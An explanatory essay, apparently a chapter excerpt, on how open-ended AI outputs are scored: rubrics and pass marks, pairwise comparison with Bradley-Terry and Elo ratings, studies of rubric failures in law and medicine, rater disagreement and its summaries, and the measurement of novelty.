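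The judge scores a response by deciding which of the rubric's criteria it meets and adding up their points. Some rubrics subtract points for faults. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, gives each criterion between −10 and 10 points and divides a response's sum by the total positive points available. If a rubric offers 20 positive points, a response that earns 15 of them but contains a fault worth −9 scores 6 out of 20, or 30%.

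Many rubrics add a *threshold*, or pass mark. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI benchmark, includes 60 research problems in physics, chemistry and biology. Scientists wrote each problem to resemble part of a real project that would take a researcher at least three to five hours. Each has its own 10-point rubric, which rewards correct intermediate steps as well as the final result. In one chemistry rubric, a response earns a full point for explaining how a compound's absorption of light follows from its electronic structure, half a point for describing the absorption without making that link clear, and nothing for misreading it.

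A response to a FrontierScience problem succeeds if it earns at least 7 points. GPT-5, the judge, read each response and the rubric and returned the total. GPT-5.2, which tied with GPT-5 for the best result among the nine models tested at publication, reached 7 points in 25% of attempts. The pass mark discards much of the partial credit, since a model that earned 6 points on every problem would score 0%, while one that earned 7 would score 100%. Wang and colleagues note that other users could lower the threshold or report average points. They also warn that a rubric is less objective than a check on a single number, and that its results depend on the judge's ability.

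A rubric can fail an adequate response by requiring one particular method. Suppose a rubric with a pass mark of 7 out of 10 is used to score repairs to an online shop that sometimes charges customers twice. One programmer rewrites the payment step, and it works perfectly. Another makes the server ignore repeated order numbers but breaks refunds. If the rubric requires the second method, it can fail the first repair even though that repair works.

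| Criterion | Points available | Rewritten payment step | Server ignores repeats, refunds broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer who clicks twice or reloads the page pays once | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Refunds and ordinary orders still work | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A note explains the cause of the fault | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The server ignores repeated order numbers | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 8 |

The rewritten payment step does everything the shop needs but fails because it loses 4 points on the last criterion, while the repair passes even though it breaks refunds.

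The weights and the pass mark together produced this result. With a pass mark of 7, a response can lose 3 points and still pass, so it must meet any criterion worth 4 or more but can miss one worth 3 or less if it meets all the others. Here the method is required and working refunds are optional, which is surely the reverse of what the shop's owner wants.

A mild form of the same fault appears in a sample physics rubric from FrontierScience. The problem states that the solver "need only consider" the first two terms (harmonics) of an infinite sum, but one criterion gives a point for restricting the analysis to those two. A judge who applied it literally would withhold that point from a solver who correctly kept a third term. Losing the point would not fail an otherwise perfect answer, but it could bring a 7 down to a 6.

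Nagl explains that under German examination law, examiners may not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues it consistently, even when it departs from the model solution. They may still give a weakly argued solution fewer points. Nagl found no study that had tested whether automatic graders of legal answers follow this rule.

Weights can also fail to match the importance of the criteria. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined rubrics written by experts for two benchmarks of professional and computer tasks. GPT-5.5 wrote five expert roles for each task, and a language model voted in each role on whether each criterion was essential. In 10 of 48 rubrics, the criteria voted less essential tended to carry more points. This shows a conflict between a model's view of importance and the human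 experts' weights, and the experts may sometimes have been right.

Aich and colleagues also calculate what share of the full score a response gets if it misses one essential criterion and meets all the others. If the criterion is worth *w* points out of a total of *W*, and the rubric has no penalties, the share is 1 − *w*/*W*. For example, if the criterion is worth 1 point out of 10, the response still gets 90%. Rubric authors can calculate this share before anyone uses the rubric and compare it with the pass mark.

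### Pairwise comparison

In a *pairwise comparison*, a judge sees two responses to the same task and says which is better. The method goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people compare two things more reliably than they assign a value to one. Pairwise comparison needs no scale, so judges can't become more generous with their marks.

One comparison gives only a preference, so evaluators collect many and convert them into ratings. The usual tool is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a strength, written here as *a* for response A and *b* for response B, and predicts how often judges will prefer A:

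P(A preferred to B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If the strengths are equal, the prediction is one half. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the comparisons at once. The Elo system, which Arpad Elo developed for chess, makes the same prediction with a different unit:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two ratings. After every game, chess organisations raise the rating of a player who did better than the formula predicted and lower the rating of one who did worse.

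Suppose 40 judges compare two repairs to the shop, and 30 prefer repair A. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The share preferring A is 30/40, or 0.75.
2. The odds in favour of A are 30 to 10, or 3 to 1.
3. The gap in Bradley-Terry strength is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10.
4. The gap in Elo points is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of 3, about 191.

With only 40 judges, the estimated gap is imprecise. A 95% confidence interval for the true share preferring A runs from about 60% to 86%, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 70 to 310 points.

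The formula also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If A leads B by 191 points and B leads C by 191, then A should lead C by 382. Each 191-point lead means odds of about 3 to 1, which multiply to 9 to 1, so nine judges in ten should prefer A to C. The prediction fails if judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which can happen when each response is strong in a different respect.

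A rating of this kind doesn't show whether either response is good enough. If 30 of 40 judges prefer repair A to repair B because its code is tidier, A is rated 191 points higher, whether both repairs work perfectly or both still let a customer who reloads the page pay twice. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 to every rating changes no prediction, and no particular rating marks the point at which a response becomes adequate. To find out whether a response is adequate, the evaluator has to ask a separate question, such as whether the shop could use the repair.

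### Comparisons and rubrics on the same legal work

Yang and colleagues tested rubrics against comparisons. They used 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private collection made by the legal AI company Harvey. One task is to revise a contract clause in the client's favour, and another is to write a checklist for closing a share purchase. AI-written responses were judged by 51 practising attorneys with a median of ten years' experience.

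These tasks have no answer key, so Yang and colleagues had to create the differences in quality themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the responses from prompts that set one level ("excellent", "good" or "intermediate") for all six qualities, which included analytical depth, precision and completeness. It wrote 50 versions at each level for every task, so two attorneys rarely saw identical text.

Each attorney alternated between the two methods from task to task and never used both on the same task. For a rubric task, the attorney scored one response from each level on that task's rubric, which legal experts at Harvey had developed. For a comparison task, they judged the three possible pairs of responses. The study produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

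| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgements that favoured the higher level (rubric ties count half) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

To calculate the rank correlation, Yang and colleagues pooled the attorneys' judgements on each task, ranked the three levels by average rubric score or by Bradley-Terry strength from pairwise comparisons, and compared each ranking with the intended one. The pairwise comparisons placed "excellent" above "intermediate" in 29 of the 30 tasks, while rubric scores did so in 17, barely better than chance. The comparisons also took less than half as long as rubric scoring.

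The correlation of 0.908 is much more impressive than the 66.9% beside it because it pools many judgments. Each pair of levels on each task received 17 comparisons on average. If attorneys judge independently and each is right two times in three, a majority of 17 will be right about nine times in ten. But if a rubric's criteria don't reward whatever separates the levels, pooling more attorneys' scores will make the result more precise without correcting that error.

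The result depends on whether the "excellent" responses were better. An attorney with over 30 years' experience reviewed several ways of creating the levels and judged the variation produced by prompting to be realistic. GPT-5.4 preferred the higher-level response in about two thirds of test pairs. But the prompt also affected length. The higher-level response was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so an attorney who always chose the longer one would have scored almost perfectly.

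Yang and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which twelve of the attorneys judged new versions of 300 pairs they had seen before. Each pair contained an "excellent" response and a weaker one. The excellent response stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the weaker one so that it was longer than the excellent one by about as many words as it had been shorter. The attorneys had preferred the excellent response in 70.3% of the original pairs, but they preferred it in only 43.7% of the new ones.

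In a simple model, the excellent response gains an advantage *L* from being longer and an advantage *Q* from all other differences. The preference rate is then 50% + *Q* + *L* before the rewriting and 50% + *Q* − *L* after it. Solving the two equations gives *L* = 13.3 percentage points and *Q* = 7.0, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage. With equal lengths, the attorneys would have preferred the excellent response about 57% of the time. The model assumes that rewriting changed only length, which is doubtful because a longer memo can contain more useful analysis. The effect of length could therefore reflect a bias towards long texts or a reasonable preference for thorough ones.

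Another reason for caution is that attorneys with 20 or more years in practice chose the higher level in only 55.7% of comparisons, against 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior group had only seven attorneys, so the gap may be chance, but we would also expect it if the prompt produced features that impress junior lawyers more than senior ones.

The other main reply is that the rubrics may not separate better answers from worse ones. Legal experts wrote them and other experts reviewed them, but only testing them on graded answers would show whether better answers score higher. The rubrics had between 2 and 26 criteria. When Yang and colleagues compared responses from different levels on each criterion that could earn points, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. They also examined 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and found that most of those matching the six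 qualities in the prompt concerned completeness. A rubric that mainly checks whether a memo covers certain points will barely detect differences in judgement or nuance.

Penalties caused further trouble when GPT-5.4 did the marking. The average positive points it gave the three levels rose in the intended order (9.4, 9.9 and 10.3), but so did its deductions for faults (1.9, 2.3 and 3.0). The "excellent" responses therefore had the lowest net score, about 7.3, compared with about 7.5 and 7.6 for the lower two levels. Longer responses may give a strict judge more to object to. They may also contain more real errors, in which case the low scores were partly justified and the "excellent" label was partly wrong.

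JudgmentBench is therefore good evidence that comparisons are quicker and more sensitive to the differences this prompt created, but weaker evidence that they measure the quality of legal work better than a well-tested rubric would.

A marked rubric also shows students which points their answers missed, whereas students who lose a comparison learn only that another answer won. Nagl considers grading against stated criteria the most auditable approach, because a candidate or a court can check the standard, how the examiner applied it and the final decision. Nagl therefore recommends it as the default for legal assessment, even after considering the JudgmentBench result.

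Rubrics are also easier to reuse than pairwise comparisons. Once experts have written a rubric, a judge can score a new response on its own, while a comparison always needs a second response. A judge can use a rubric to credit a sound argument that ends in a wrong conclusion, which a verdict of "B is better" doesn't record. Yang and colleagues suggest combining the methods by having judges read the rubric before comparing two responses, without adding up its points.

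### What fixed criteria miss

A rubric can reward the content its writers expect, but a response can go wrong in ways they didn't foresee. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in medicine. The study used three benchmarks with rubrics, including 500 conversations from HealthBench. OpenAI's o3 model wrote a reply to each question, and a second model inserted one error into a copy of the reply, leaving the rest almost unchanged. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, invented studies and missed drug interactions. An AI judge then scored the original and the altered copy against the same rubric.

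Twelve clinicians and medical students checked a sample of 117 pairs, with two reviewers per pair. In 80.3% of the reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

Ties were the most common outcome on all three benchmarks. Farrow and colleagues give each pair 1 if the original scored higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the altered copy scored higher, then take the average. A rubric that always favours the original gets 1, and one that doesn't distinguish the replies gets 0.5. HealthBench did best at 0.599, so the original won only about 20 percentage points more often than it lost. HealthBench Professional, whose rubrics have about two criteria per question compared with 11 in HealthBench, was close to 0.5.

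Some of the most dangerous errors, wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds, seldom changed the rubric score, though the reviewers agreed that they could change a patient's care. For example, a rubric might give points for recommending the right drug and for advising a follow-up visit. A reply that does both but recommends a hundred times the safe dose still earns those points, unless a criterion states the dose. Errors in treatment or in judging urgency were easier to catch, because rubric authors expect them and often write criteria about them.

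More specific criteria help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. In a separate test on 490 pairs of correct and incorrect medical answers, Farrow and colleagues took a set of detailed rubrics and removed the criteria that checked particular facts. On the hardest pairs, the share in which both answers tied rose from 3.6% to 39%.

The experiment probably doesn't measure exactly how often rubrics miss errors in practice. A model inserted the errors on purpose, and real mistakes may be more or less obvious. Nobody had checked that the original replies were correct, so some ties may have been between two flawed replies. Both points affect the size of the figures more than the explanation, since getting a fact wrong can't change the score if no criterion mentions that fact.

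Farrow and colleagues tried two fixes. They first added criteria that named the types of error they had inserted. These criteria caught 90.6% of the invented studies and 61.8% of the treatment errors, but writing them required knowing the error types in advance, and the judge also flagged real studies published after its training as invented. Next, for 380 pairs that had tied, they had a model check each claim in the replies against a web search. This caught about 78% of the inserted errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original replies, and without an independent check nobody knows how many of those claims were false.

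### Rewriting criteria after reading the answers

If authors can't foresee every good or bad response, they can read some responses and then revise the criteria. Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *RubricCraft*, automate this for spreadsheets. They illustrate the idea with a request to add a Total column to one sheet and leave the other sheets unchanged. A sensible rubric checks that the column exists, that the totals are right and that no other sheet has changed. Three attempts then come in:

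- One uses formulas, so the totals update when someone changes a monthly figure.
- One pastes in the same totals as fixed numbers.
- One uses formulas but also restyles a header on another sheet.

The attempts with formulas and with fixed numbers receive the same score, although most users would want totals that update. The rubric is *incomplete* because no criterion covers a difference that matters. It also doesn't say whether a change of style, such as the restyled header, counts as a change to the sheet, so the score depends on the judge. Hasanbeig and colleagues call such a criterion *non-checkable*. They also look for *unfair* criteria, which responses fail even though they do what the task asked, and for criteria that every attempt passes or every attempt fails. Criteria with such uniform results aren't always faulty, since a safety requirement may be worth keeping even if every attempt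 meets it.

RubricCraft runs these checks in a loop. AI agents attempt the task in different ways, a judge marks each attempt and cites evidence, and another agent compares the attempts and lists defects in the rubric. A separate agent rewrites the faulty criteria, and the judge can mark the same attempts again with the revised rubric.

Hasanbeig and colleagues tested RubricCraft on 259 tasks from SpreadsheetBench v2, which compares the cells of a submitted workbook with a reference solution. They classed an output as wrong if fewer than 80% of the required cells matched. The RubricCraft rubrics passed 29.5% of the wrong outputs, while simpler rubrics that the same model wrote from the task and the original workbook passed 42.6%. Of the 190 outputs that the benchmark accepted, the RubricCraft rubrics failed none and the simpler rubrics failed 2.6%.

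Most of this gain was present before RubricCraft read any attempts. Its first draft performed about as well as the finished rubric. That draft was written with access to the differences between the original workbook and the reference solution, which the simpler rubrics lacked. In the main experiment, the system read only one attempt at a time, so it had no differing solutions to compare.

The better test of the idea compared attempts by three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5. It led RubricCraft to change 29 rubrics, 20 of which had survived the check against a single attempt. AI agents reviewed 19 of those 20 changes and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 harmful and 4 neutral. They also found that the reference solution was wrong in 11 of the 19 tasks. The harmful changes included one that accepted a mistake all three models had made. Reading several solutions helps uncover an unfair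 criterion only if the solvers don't share the same error.

Another fix keeps the criteria but combines them differently. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) tests how AI tutors respond to students who refuse to work, become upset or lose attention. Its 923 conversations are based on published case studies of real students, and its criteria come from methods that helped those students. A teacher could reasonably offer a reluctant student a choice of exercises or start with a very short one. An ordinary rubric would give each method some of the points, so a tutor who used one well would lose marks for leaving out the other.

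*TutorCaseBench* instead counts a response as successful if it meets at least one criterion, on the reasoning that requiring several would favour broad, abstract responses over those that clearly apply a single approach. The rubrics average between two and three criteria. Even under this rule, Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 11 models tested, succeeded in only 55.8% of cases. It did better when asked what the tutor should say or do next (67.0%) than when asked for a plan covering several weeks (43.3%).

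The rule would also fix the rubric for the online shop. The last criterion could give its 4 points for a rewritten payment step as well as for a server that ignores repeated order numbers, and the working repair would then score 10 instead of 6. Someone still has to list the acceptable methods, though. A tutor who calms a student in a way that no case study records can still fail on *TutorCaseBench*, and a longer list makes it easier for a response to match something by luck.

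## What should a score do when competent judges disagree?

Ratings, rubrics and pairwise comparisons depend on judges, and competent judges often disagree about open-ended work. One reader may find "time is a landlord who raises the rent every year" witty and give it 5 out of 5, while another finds it laboured and gives it 2. Whether evaluators should average the two scores, as most would, depends on why the readers disagree.

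Averaging makes sense if disagreement is noise. On this view the metaphor has one true quality, and each rating is that quality plus some error, perhaps because the rater was tired or misread the scale. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so the average of many ratings is closer to the true quality than most single ratings. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) lists lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and administrators' mistakes as typical sources of noise. Evaluators can generally reduce this noise by correcting the mistake or improving the instructions.

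Disagreement on open tasks can also reflect legitimate differences in taste. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. Both readers may be right about what the landlord metaphor is worth to them, and an average of 3.5 represents neither reader's judgment.

Raters usually disagree both because they interpret an answer differently and because they make mistakes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) sets out a statistical model that includes both. Asking the same people to rate the same answer again a few weeks later would help separate the two, since people's tastes tend to persist longer than their mistakes.

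### What an average hides

Suppose 25 people rate two short stories from 1 to 5. The first gets 25 threes, and the second gets 12 ones, 12 fives and one three. Both stories average 3, but everyone finds the first passable, while almost everyone either loves or hates the second. The second average is also less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.2 to 3.8.

*Shannon entropy* measures how evenly ratings spread over the available scores. If *p* is the share of raters who chose a particular score, the entropy is

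H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where the sum runs over every score that someone chose. The first story has an entropy of 0 and the second about 1.20. The maximum on a five-point scale is 2.32, when equal numbers of raters choose each score.

Entropy ignores the distance between scores. A story with 12 threes, 12 fours and a five has the same entropy as the divisive story, 1.20, although its readers nearly agree. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, separates the two, at 1.96 for the divisive story and 0.57 for this one. Entropy also needs many raters, and *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) warns that estimating it from a few ratings introduces bias. Three people can choose at most three different scores, so their entropy can't exceed 1.58 however divided the wider public is.

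### The Infinity-Chat ratings

Jiang and colleagues collected enough ratings to measure such disagreement, using 50 queries from their Infinity-Chat collection. For each query, they had 25 people score each of 15 language model responses from 1 to 5, giving 18,750 absolute ratings. They also had 25 people compare each of 10 pairs of responses per query and say whether one was much better than the other, slightly better or about the same, giving 12,500 pairwise preferences.

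The 2,296 raters came from Prolific. All had English as their first language and at least a secondary education, so they were competent as ordinary users, not as experts. The instructions told unsure raters to follow their intuition, so the ratings probably reflect noise as well as taste. Each of the 25 ratings came from a different person, so the data can't separate noise from taste.

Entropy was high for many of the responses and pairs. For the pairs, Jiang and colleagues also used a simpler measure of disagreement:

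D = 1 − (max(A, B) + T/2) / N

A and B are the numbers of raters who preferred each response, T is the number who called them similar, and N is the total number of raters. A 13 to 12 split gives 1 − 13/25 = 0.48, and a 24 to 1 split gives 1 − 24/25 = 0.04.

If all 25 raters choose "similar", D is 1 − 12.5/25 = 0.50, its highest possible value, even though everyone agrees. Rearranging the formula gives D = 1/2 − |A − B|/(2N), so D measures only how narrow the margin is. It can't distinguish two responses that divide the raters from two that everyone finds equally good.

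### Do models do worse on disputed answers?

Jiang and colleagues compared average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and two AI judges, GPT-4o and Prometheus, which each used two sets of criteria. The language models' scores were based on *perplexity*, which measures how improbable a text is under the model, with less improbable texts counting as better. Across all 750 responses, the average correlations with human ratings were 0.361 for perplexity, 0.330 for reward models and 0.305 for AI judges. The correlations were lower when the researchers kept only responses of similar quality, or only those on which people disagreed most.

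Jiang and colleagues conclude that current models handle equally good answers badly. They say that a reward model gives such answers very different scores, and that a system trained on those scores learns to favour one of them.

But correlations also fall whenever the range of scores narrows. Height predicts weight fairly well among adults in general and hardly at all among people between 170 and 172 centimetres tall, because the remaining differences in height are tiny. A standard formula estimates the size of this effect. If *r* is the correlation in the full set, and *u* is the standard deviation of the human scores in the subset divided by that in the full set, the expected correlation in the subset is

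*r′* = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

Trimming a fifth of a bell-shaped distribution from its two ends gives a *u* of about 0.66. The table uses that value for the AI judge and the reward model with the highest full-set correlations, and for one of the language models.

| Model | All 750 responses | 598 most similar | Expected from range alone | All 500 pairs | 400 most disputed | Expected from range alone |
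|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.434 | 0.277 | 0.30 | 0.239 | 0.054 | 0.16 |
| Tulu 3 reward model | 0.462 | 0.351 | 0.32 | 0.404 | 0.232 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity | 0.364 | 0.266 | 0.25 | 0.431 | 0.300 | 0.30 |

For single responses, the narrower range explains more than four fifths of GPT-4o's drop and all of the drop for the other two. For pairs, it explains all of Llama's drop, about 70% of the reward model's and less than half of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o may therefore be worse at judging close pairs, although a correlation based on 400 pairs is uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction. These estimates are rough because human scores don't exactly follow a bell curve and the formula assumes ordinary correlations. The paper's correlations are described as ordinary in the text but as rank correlations in the captions.

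A check by Jiang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they kept the most similar 80% of responses to each query, the average correlation for reward models was 0.316, almost as high as in the full set. When they chose the most similar 80% from all queries pooled, it was 0.183. Choosing within each query preserves the differences between queries, so the scores keep more of their range.

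The effect of rater disagreement depends on how the researchers measured it. Among the 120 single responses with the highest entropy, the average correlation fell by half for perplexity, to 0.170, but only from 0.305 to 0.287 for AI judges. Among the 120 with the most raters outside the majority, the average correlation for AI judges rose to 0.338. Smaller subsets gave correlations near zero, but a correlation based on 30 responses is uncertain by more than 0.3 in either direction.

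Correlation is also a poor way to test whether a model recognises equally good answers. If a model correctly gave five equally good metaphors the same score, its scores would have no correlation with the human averages, because they would not vary. Comparing the spread of the model's scores with the spread of the human averages would be a more direct test.

The study also lacks a human benchmark. If a 26th person would also match the average poorly on disputed answers, we learn little about the models from their poor results. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for three sets of human ratings on software, covering summaries of code, programmers' notes explaining a change, and the readability of code. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Overall, the best AI judges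 from the original studies agreed less with the panel than a single human rater did.

Picking items because certain raters disagreed on them ensures that those raters look inconsistent, so almost anyone outside the group looks better. On the most disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo seemed to beat people because its agreement with the panel's median rating was between 0.41 and 0.45, while the human raters' agreement with one another was near zero. He and colleagues then put a human rater in the model's place and used the other two raters to decide which summaries were disputed. The human's lead was 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python, against 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo on the same summaries. Newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) did not consistently improve on the older judges.

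### Experts without a rubric

Psychologists often deal with differences in taste by asking several experts to rate the same works. In Teresa Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique, published in 1982, people with experience in a field independently rate works such as poems or collages. They get no rubric or definition of creativity, and they judge the works relative to one another. Researchers then check whether the judges agree and average their ratings. Lloyd-Cox, Pickering and Bhattacharya (2022), in *Evaluating Creativity*, call the technique the gold standard in psychology for rating creativity as a single quality.

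Agreement under these conditions is informative because the judges could not have taken it from a rubric or from one another. It suggests that they are responding to something in the works and that a similar panel would give similar scores. That something may not be creativity, since experts can share a liking for polish, length or the current fashion. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, length probably accounted for much of the attorneys' preference for the "excellent" legal work. Agreement among poets also doesn't show that other readers would rank the poems the same way.

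A panel's average can be reliable even when its members barely agree. If *k* judges have an average pairwise correlation of *r*, the reliability of their average is usually calculated as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the average pairwise correlation among 16 experts' ratings was only 0.158, but the reliability of their average was 0.75 by this formula, above the 0.7 that researchers often accept. For three such experts, it would be 0.36. Most of the ratings were near the top of the scale, which probably also lowered the correlation.

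Closer agreement doesn't make a panel more correct. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared three human examiners with three language models on 15 essay answers from the Thai bar exam. The models agreed with one another much more than the examiners did, but the difference came from three answers on points where the regulations are silent. On the other 12, the two panels were about equally consistent, with alphas of 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models. An evaluator who preferred the models for their consistency would be rewarding them for giving similar marks where the regulations don't settle the question.

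### Why raters weigh novelty and usefulness differently

Two judges can agree on how new and how useful an idea is but still disagree on how creative it is, because they weigh the two qualities differently. Lloyd-Cox and colleagues recruited 121 people and analysed the ratings of about 110. Each person rated 48 unusual uses for a table or a shoe and 10 real proposals for reviving declining cities. They rated every idea from 1 to 7 for novelty, usefulness and, last, creativity, which the instructions left undefined. The researchers calculated how strongly each person's novelty and usefulness ratings predicted their creativity ratings.

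| Type of idea | Average weight on novelty | Average weight on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Urban projects | 0.38 | 0.24 |

Novelty counted for more than usefulness in judging both object uses and projects, but usefulness mattered much more for the projects, which somebody might build. Raters differed widely in the weight they gave usefulness. For object uses, it averaged 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.33, so many raters probably treated useful ideas as less creative.

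Personality explained only a little of the variation in how raters weighted novelty and usefulness. Participants who scored higher on openness (imagination and artistic curiosity) gave more weight to novelty when rating object uses (a correlation of 0.23) and more weight to usefulness when rating projects (0.20). Those who scored higher on intellect also gave more weight to novelty for object uses (0.22). The largest of these correlations accounts for about 5% of the variation between raters. Willingness to take risks made no detectable difference. Lloyd-Cox and colleagues tested 16 such correlations, and three passed the usual 5% threshold, where chance alone would produce about one. There is better evidence that the weights depend on the type of idea, although the project weights are based on only ten ideas per person.

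### Averages, distributions and groups

A mean is the easiest summary for ranking systems, and it works well when raters are all trying to estimate the same thing. Even then, it can hide the most important rating. If 24 clinicians give a treatment plan 5 and one gives it 1 after noticing a fatal dose, the mean is 4.84. In that case someone needs to check the dose, and adding more raters won't help.

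A distribution gives the number of raters who chose each score. For the divisive story, the counts for scores 1 to 5 are 12, 0, 1, 0 and 12, from which anyone can calculate the mean. The distribution doesn't rank the two stories, so anyone choosing between them must state the purpose of the choice. An editor who needs a story that no reader will hate should take the one with 25 threes. A magazine that wants some readers to love each story should take the divisive one, which 48% of raters scored 4 or 5, compared with none for the other.

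Scores by group can explain a split. If the 12 fives came from teenagers and the 12 ones from their parents, a publisher of teenage fiction would know that the story appeals to its readers. Evaluators should define the groups before they see the scores, because sorting raters by whether they liked the story always produces two opposed groups. Each group may also contain few raters. In the Infinity-Chat experiment, Canadians made up 12.5% of the raters who disclosed their background, or about three of the 25 people rating each response.

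He and colleagues also recommend grouping items by how closely human raters agree, so that readers can see how well an AI judge does on each group. For a single figure, they propose Human-Ceiling Agreement, on which random scoring gets 0 and a typical human rater gets 1. It gives more weight to items on which human raters agree more closely, and none to an item rated 1, 3 and 5. This is sensible if disagreement is noise, but it gives little weight to answers on which tastes differ. In one set of ratings, the most disputed half of the benchmark received 17% of the weight.

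All these summaries require the individual ratings, which He and colleagues urge benchmark makers to publish. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that major public datasets of human preferences contain either one person's choice or a single consensus label for each item. Such a label doesn't show whether 25 people would all have chosen the same response or split 13 to 12.

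## How is the novelty of a single answer measured?

To score an answer for novelty, a scorer must decide what to compare it with. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2004) separates two senses of "new". An idea is *psychologically* creative if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it. It is *historically* creative if, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* comparing the healing power of sleep to knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Her remark is creative only in the psychological sense, because she thought of it herself but Shakespeare wrote it first.

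Nobody can test either sense directly. Proving that an idea was new to the girl would take a record of everything she had read and heard, and proving that it was new in history would take a search of every earlier idea, including unrecorded ones. Language models are a partial exception because their training text records what went into them, but most developers keep that text private. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) did the main study in *Death of the Novel(ty)* on the OLMo models because OLMo's training text, trillions of words and word fragments, is public.

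In practice, scorers settle for a smaller comparison set. The usual ones are:

- the answers that other people in the same study gave to the same question
- the answers of a separate group, tested beforehand
- the answers of other AI models to the same prompt
- a large collection of web text
- a fixed description of what is typical, such as the body of an animal on Earth

An answer can be new compared with one set of answers and ordinary compared with another. Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021), in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*, give the example of using a paper clip to change the card in a smartphone. When they wrote, this was one of the most common uses people named, but a decade earlier it had been rare. A scorer who compared a 2021 answer with answers from 2011 would therefore have rated this use as highly original.

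### Counting how many people gave the same answer

Psychologists have long measured novelty by counting. In the Alternative Uses Task, which Guilford devised, people list as many uses as they can for an object such as a brick. The simplest rarity score for a use is

rarity = 1 − *n*/*N*

where *N* is the number of people who took the test and *n* is the number who named that use. If 60 people out of 100 say "doorstop", it scores 0.40. If one person suggests grinding the brick into red pigment, that scores 0.99.

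Some researchers divide by the number of answers instead. Agnoli, Mastria and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine supports idea originality*, give the example of 20 answers for a brick, 8 of them "vase", which gives "vase" a rarity of 0.60. The two methods give different scores when people list several uses each. If the 100 people above gave five uses each, "doorstop" would be 60 of 500 answers, and its score would rise from 0.40 to 0.88.

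Other studies award points, following the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, a set of exercises from 1966. In *Assessing creativity independently of language*, a use earned one point if it made up no more than 5% of all answers and two points if it made up no more than 1%. *The association between creativity and 7R polymorphism in the dopamine receptor D4* took its frequencies from a separate group of 100 people. A use earned no points if 5% or more of them had listed it, one point if 2% to 5% had, and two points if it was rarer. A use with a frequency of 1.5% would earn one point in the language study and two in the dopamine study. Using a separate group keeps a participant's score from depending on who else took part. With only 100 people, though, a use that one of them listed earns the same two points as a use that one person in a million would think of.

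Before counting answers, someone has to decide which ones are the same. Agnoli and colleagues deleted phrases such as "used for" and merged singulars with plurals, which is fairly safe. It is harder to decide whether two similar uses are the same idea. Suppose 4 of the 20 answers for a brick were "flowerpot" alongside the 8 for "vase". They would score 0.80 and 0.60 if counted separately, but both would score 0.40 if counted as one idea.

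Agnoli and colleagues also compared rarity with human judgement. Eighty young adults had two minutes to find uses for each of five objects. Two experts rated every use for originality from 1 to 5, asking whether it was uncommon, remote from ordinary thinking and clever. The correlation between people's average rarity scores and their average ratings was −0.03. The analysis covered 73 people, so the true correlation could be about 0.2 in either direction, which would still be weak. One likely reason is that rarity covers only the first of the experts' three criteria. Another is that the experts could draw on their wider experience, while the formula compares a use only with the other answers in the sample.

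### Distance in meaning

Semantic distance does without other people's answers. It relies on embeddings, the lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The distance between two texts *a* and *b* is

*d*(*a*, *b*) = 1 − cos(*a*, *b*)

where the cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they point in opposite directions. To score a use for a brick, a program measures the distance between "brick" and the proposed use.

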